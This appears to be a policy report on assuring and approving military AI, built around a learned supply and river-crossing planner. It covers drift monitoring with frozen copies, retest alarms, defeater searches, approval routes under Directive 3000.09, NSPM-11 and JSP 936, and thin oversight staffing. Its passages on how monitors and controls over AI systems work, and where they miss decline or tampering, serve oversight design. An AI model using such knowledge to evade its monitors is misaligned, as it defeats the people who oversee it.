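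However, success at one stage is only partial evidence that the system is ready for the next. A thousand safe deliveries in the rear show that the trucks, radios and software work together, but show almost nothing about how the system would handle ambushes if nobody there was trying to stop the trucks. The comparison with a resident fails here, because a hospital can assume that a resident who does well in easy cases has general knowledge that helps in harder ones, while the army has no such reason to trust a learned policy. The army should therefore require separate evidence for each stage, such as a new round of attacks by a trained opponent before the planner schedules convoys near the front.

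### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing of AI-enabled systems to continue after they enter service, though the manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. One reason to continue testing, according to the department's guidebook on autonomous systems, is that many of the most serious failures are so rare that tests before fielding are unlikely to find them.

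An army that relies on monitoring the planner's performance can easily miss the loss of a small advantage. Suppose the planner delivers on time in 78 percent of missions, and the army reviews its record every 50 missions and retests it if 32 or fewer were on time. A planner that still performs at 78 percent will trigger a retest in about 2 percent of reviews. If its true rate has fallen to 70 percent, which is worse than the manual's 72, it will trigger a retest in only 22 percent of reviews.

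A stricter alarm would go off constantly, and waiting for more missions would leave a bad planner in use for longer. It is therefore better to monitor the assumptions in the assurance case as well as the results. The army can count how often the fleet falls outside the range of 60 to 120 trucks, compare real driving times with the simulators' predictions, and ask intelligence officers whether ambushes still resemble the simulated ones. Any of these checks could reveal a problem before deliveries start arriving late.

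For systems that accumulate memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified. Testers regularly give the frozen and fielded copies the same live inputs, and a growing difference between their outputs shows that the fielded copy has drifted. They also warn that an alarm whose baseline updates itself can miss a slow decline, so it needs a fixed reference beside it. If the system's policy is fixed, both copies should give identical answers, and any difference points to a fault or tampering. The comparison cannot show that the enemy has changed, because two copies of the same fixed policy will still agree.

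Approval rates are hard to interpret because, as Richard and colleagues point out, officers approve more recommendations when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes a habit. Recording why officers reject plans better indicates whether they are still checking them.

The army should decide in advance how it will respond to changes and failures. For the supply planner, any update to the policy could require new simulator runs, and a new enemy tactic could require training a new opponent. The army should withdraw the planner immediately if a schedule breaks a fuel limit after passing the checking program, because one of the safeguards has failed. It should do the same if it discovers that both simulators have the same serious error. In less clear cases, it could return the planner to shadow use until testers finish their work.

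Withdrawing the planner works only if people can still do its job. After a year of approving its schedules, a transport section may have nobody who has planned 100 trucks by hand. If the staff plans without the software one day in ten, they keep the skill, and the army can keep comparing their schedules with the planner's. The army loses some of the planner's advantage on those days, but the loss is small because the advantage is only a few percentage points.

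### The criticism that assurance cases invite confirmation

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case limited to safety) that took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

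Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base took no part in preparing its safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it left 40 percent of the risks open or without proper remedies, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that people tended to use safety cases to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Ten thousand simulated victories by a self-play planner could create the same complacency as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

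*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls building a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, because developers look for the strongest argument that their system is safe and so tend to notice evidence that supports it. The paper proposes a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a structured method, this search can also suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial.

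*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each doubt. A card for the supply planner might say that both simulators copied their ambush model from the same old study. It would name the source of the doubt, an engineer who compared the code, and classify the doubt as observed rather than hypothetical. The card would also list the parts of the case that the doubt affects. This doubt undermines the planner's lead in two simulators and also affects the claim about 48-hour plans, because testers ran those missions in the same simulators. Without the card, a reviewer might lower confidence in only one of those two rows of the table.

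The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement" and places it in a continuing debate that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The comparison cannot settle whether safety cases work, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without them.

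There is better evidence that people find more faults when they deliberately look for danger. Leveson co-wrote the handbook for a method called STPA, in which analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and work back to the decisions that could cause them. The Department of Defense describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the test flights. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. One issue was that the manoeuvre for returning control to a person might be unsafe. This is only one case, but it suggests that an approval process can miss many safety problems.

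The people who search for defeaters also need real independence. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found the Nimrod case "riddled with errors" even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. An army could check its challengers by planting a few bad arguments in a draft case and counting how many they find. It can also give them evidence that the developers could not prepare for. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, and the supply planner's testers could likewise withhold a set of maps and enemy tactics.

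Despite the failure of the Nimrod's safety case, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. But he wanted them to be renamed "risk cases", made much shorter, and written by the armed forces themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For the supply planner, those people would include the drivers, who may be the only ones who know that an old truck with a full load uses more fuel than the official figures show.

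## Who approves a system and under which rules

An assurance case protects troops only if an official has to read it before the troops use the system. In the United States, which official reads it depends largely on whether the system counts as a weapon. Suppose an army wants both an armed ground robot that finds enemy vehicles and fires on them without human approval, and the planner that recommends forty movements and feints at the river. The robot needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. No comparable review applies to the planner, even though it could put a whole brigade at risk.

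### The route for an autonomous weapon

The robot falls under Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. The directive's most recent update was in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under that version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

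The robot's sponsors need approval twice, with a legal review each time. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the robot. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

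Between the reviews, the sponsors have to test the robot under realistic conditions and show that it functions as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. If machine learning later changes how the robot operates, testers have to examine it again.

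The words "as anticipated" are ambiguous when a weapon has learned its own tactics. Suppose a robot has learned to wait beside a burning wreck, where enemy sensors miss it. If the words refer to results, the robot passes as long as it destroys enemy vehicles and nothing else, but if they refer to conduct, it fails because nobody anticipated the tactic. The first reading is probably the sensible one, but it requires testers to check for side effects of a tactic they did not expect, such as danger to medics who approach the wreck.

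Many weapons do not need the senior review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", and that it exempts cyber weapons. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide sponsors, but imposed no major new limits.

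Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. Breaking Defense reports that no weapon had needed it by 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department did not answer repeated questions about whether any system had gone through the revised process. The written procedure is demanding, but there is no public record that it has approved, changed or stopped a weapon with learned tactics.

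### The unfinished revision of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to be reviewed yearly after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but there was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

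Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the schedule soon after the signing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would prevent a "compressed" rewrite from causing unintended harm to American and allied troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Others want the Pentagon to use the time to settle definitions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Who has to approve a weapon depends on its label, so a sponsor who can choose the label may be able to choose the easier approval route.

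Congress may write part of the process into law. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it. But the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires it to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would go much further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would make the senior review a legal requirement and add criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For learned tactics, these reports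 might be the most useful part, because testers in one programme could look for a fault that had appeared unexpectedly in another. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it is not an attempt to stop such weapons. Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

### What binds a planner that only recommends

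Directive 3000.09 covers functions in weapon systems. If a developer builds target-ranking software into a missile launcher, the directive applies, though the launcher may not need senior review because an operator still selects the target. The directive does not cover planning software that runs on a headquarters computer.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should change part of this and treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would make sense for software that finds and ranks targets, since an officer who approves a thousand of its suggestions a day may add little to each decision. It would help less with the river planner, which mainly decides where friendly units go and can get a battalion destroyed in a bad feint without choosing a target.

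The planner still has to satisfy several other rules, none of which tests whether its tactics are sound:

| Rule | What an official would check for the river planner |
|---|---|
| Authorization to operate on a military network | Whether an intruder could read or alter the plans |
| Operational testing required by law for major programmes | Whether a unit can do its job with the planner, if the purchase is large enough to qualify |
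| The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 | Whether the planner has a defined use, testing within that use, and a way to switch it off |
| NSPM-11 | Whether the planner is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| Law of war | Whether the commander's orders, including any based on the plan, are lawful |

NSPM-11 has the widest reach, because its duty to test applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Testers can apply this definition to the planner's fuel calculations, but not easily to the forty movements, which have no test oracle. Its definition of robustness is more promising, since it includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", such as when the summer planner is tested on a frozen river. But that definition concerns unfamiliar conditions, and a plan can be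 hard to understand even when the conditions are familiar.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defence act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses. These efforts could eventually give the planner's testers a standard to work to. But a framework designed around language models might measure factual errors without testing the plan against an opponent trained to beat it.

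### The gap in the test guidance

Someone testing the planner today would look first at the Pentagon's two guidebooks from 2025, but neither quite fits it.

The September guidebook covers autonomous systems and excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The February guidebook covers AI-enabled systems but leaves most of reinforcement learning to a later edition. DoD Manual 5000.101 does not yet apply to reinforcement learning.

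Testers of the armed robot would have more guidance, because they could follow the autonomy guidebook and the directive would require them to consider an enemy who adapts. Testers of a planner that speeds up familiar staff work with conventional machine learning would at least have the AI guidebook and the manual. A planner that learned by exploration and only makes recommendations has the least guidance, and experts are also least able to check its answers. The department is only partly to blame, since hardly any such planners have reached the point of purchase. Their testers can also borrow methods from the autonomy guidebook, but they are not required to.

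The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who is responsible for AI policy across the Pentagon, fills some of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, describes an approach called Responsible AI. The approach starts from principles set in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan turned these into 64 lines of work and assigned them to offices throughout the department. The CDAO provides guidance, tools and training, and each military service or agency carries out the work.

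The CDAO has also published frameworks for testing AI models and for testing how people work with AI-enabled tools. The second kind matters most for a planner that only advises. The principle of governability requires that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the feints at the river might count as intended, because training was supposed to produce new ideas. Testers would have to decide whether the feints were a good idea, and the principle includes no method for that.

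### Britain, NATO and the review of new weapons

JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, sets requirements for dependable AI throughout British defence, including in software unconnected to weapons. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their organisations and sets the level of approval according to the risk. A named official would therefore have to accept the risks of a British brigade's AI planner, even if it only gave advice.

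JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. This comes closer than anything in the American directive to addressing plans that no expert can judge. But officials could interpret "appropriate" differently and reach different decisions about the same planner. A strict official might reject the forty movements because nobody can explain why they work, while a more lenient one might be satisfied if an officer knows when the plan tends to fail, such as when fewer than half the defenders have moved by evening.

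NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, resemble the American ones and apply to AI in general. They require well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also require AI to be understandable to an appropriate degree. But NATO mostly relies on its members to carry out the tests, and a principle that all of them can accept will leave a lot to national officials. A British headquarters and an American one could use the same planner in a joint operation after approving it on different evidence.

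Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy.

Whether Article 36 applies to the planner depends on what counts as a means or method of warfare. Some lawyers argue that software that directly influences attacks is a means of warfare, while others would review only the weapons that carry out its suggestions. The planner is also hard to review because a method of warfare is a way of fighting, and this software is built to find new ones. A review before purchase can examine how the planner treats protected sites, but not a tactic that it first finds during a war. Military lawyers would have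 to review such tactics as they appeared, and would be as short of time as other reviewers.

The pace of technological change already strains the review of ordinary weapons. In *Winning by the Rules*, an essay about improving these reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do.

An Article 36 review also covers only legality. It would not rule out a plan that sends a brigade onto a bridge too weak to hold it, because such a plan is legal.

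| Rules | Do they reach a planner that only recommends? | How they bear on behaviour outside doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | A weapon has to function "as anticipated" |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Robustness includes performance outside intended conditions |
| Pentagon AI principles | Yes | People have to be able to disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour |
| JSP 936 and the British principles | Yes | The relevant people have to understand outputs to an appropriate degree |
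| NATO principles | Yes | As for the Pentagon's, with a requirement that AI be understandable |
| Article 36 | Disputed | New methods of warfare have to be lawful |

None of these provisions makes departure from doctrine a reason for extra testing. That may be wise, since the brigade plan that kept no reserve broke with doctrine but was easy to check. A rule requiring extra testing for plans that experts cannot evaluate, or for conditions nobody has tested, would cover more of the dangerous cases than a rule based on doctrine.

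### Who is available to do the checking

GAO reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. That month, three of the ten authorised positions were filled in the office the Pentagon had chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible use, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

If those three people had tried to examine every use themselves, each would have had 126 to cover in a year, with less than two working days for each use. Ten people would have had about six days per use. The comparison overstates the problem, because the services are supposed to do the detailed work and many of the 378 uses are probably harmless. But a service without its own experts would look to the central office for help, and two days would not be enough to find out whether a planner's two simulators share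 a model of ambushes.

GAO examined a selection of the uses, including software that recognises targets and AI agents. It found that the CDAO had problems with staffing and collaboration. It recommended that the CDAO specify who does what in the forum where officials resolve Responsible AI issues, and how often the forum meets. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The CDAO has also moved down the hierarchy. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for developing new technology.

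The Pentagon's independent operational testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has also lost staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. With half the staff, it might manage that for a few weapons a year, but it would struggle to train a new opponent to test against after every software update.

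The shortage dates back to at least 2023, when the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems and recommended that it put a general or senior civilian in charge of the problem. In December 2025 GAO concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its weapons-testing policies to support its modernisation plans. Congress may rebuild some of the capacity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated December 8, has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, regional test hubs and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes.

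### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 holds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfect AI. On this view, an enemy who adopts a useful tool a year earlier gains a year of advantage, and troops may die for lack of software that already exists. GAO summarises the strategy as a call for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, with new timelines for development. NSPM-11 likewise blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to adoption.

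The Pentagon is reorganising how it manages uncrewed and autonomous systems. In a memo that emerged in July 2026, Hegseth ordered a new manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's planners are seeking their own authority to buy equipment. That could get good ideas into the field sooner, but it would also make independent testers more important, because the buyer would be under orders to move quickly.

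Others counter that weak testing produces systems that fail in the field or that troops refuse to use, so time saved at the start is lost later. They include CNAS and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon similarly argues that trust speeds adoption by reducing hesitancy. Kahn and colleagues' study gives this a little support, since the West Point cadets in it were more willing to change their answers for an adviser described as extensively tested.

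A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a planner would be useful for 24 months and yields one unit of benefit in each month that every brigade uses it. Without testing, 40 percent of brigades use it, which yields 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 units. After six months of testing, 80 percent use it for the remaining 18 months, which yields 14.4. Testing first gives the greater benefit here, and would do so for any delay of less than a year. But if the war will be over in eight months, immediate fielding yields 3.2 units and testing first yields only 1.6.

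That leaves out the harm from a bad planner. Testing is worth the wait when:

P(serious flaw) × P(testing finds it) × loss from the flaw > benefit lost per month × months of delay

If a system has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would cause 50 units of loss, and tests would find that flaw 60 percent of the time, testing prevents 6 units of loss on average. That justifies up to six months of delay if each month of delay causes one unit of loss. If the tests would find the flaw only 10 percent of the time, they prevent 1 unit of loss on average and justify up to one month of delay.

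This gives advocates of speed a better argument than they usually make. A long test programme that cannot detect the relevant flaw, such as another 10,000 battles in a simulator that models a bridge incorrectly, only adds delay. The same formula also favours quick tests with a good chance of finding a flaw, such as a morning spent counting vehicles across the real bridge or a week spent training an opponent.

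The case for speed is strongest for software that helps with familiar staff work. If a tool drafts a bad supply request, a clerk will probably notice and the developer can correct it the next day, so early use reveals faults as well as bringing benefits. Early use reveals less about a planner trained by exploration, because officers may not recognise its mistakes even after a defeat, and an enemy who has found a weakness has good reason to wait for an important battle before exploiting it. A 30-day deadline could therefore be reasonable for staff software but reckless for such a planner. The Pentagon could keep its deadline for most of its 378 uses and still require a test against a trained opponent and a live check of the main assumptions before a brigade follows a plan that its staff cannot judge.
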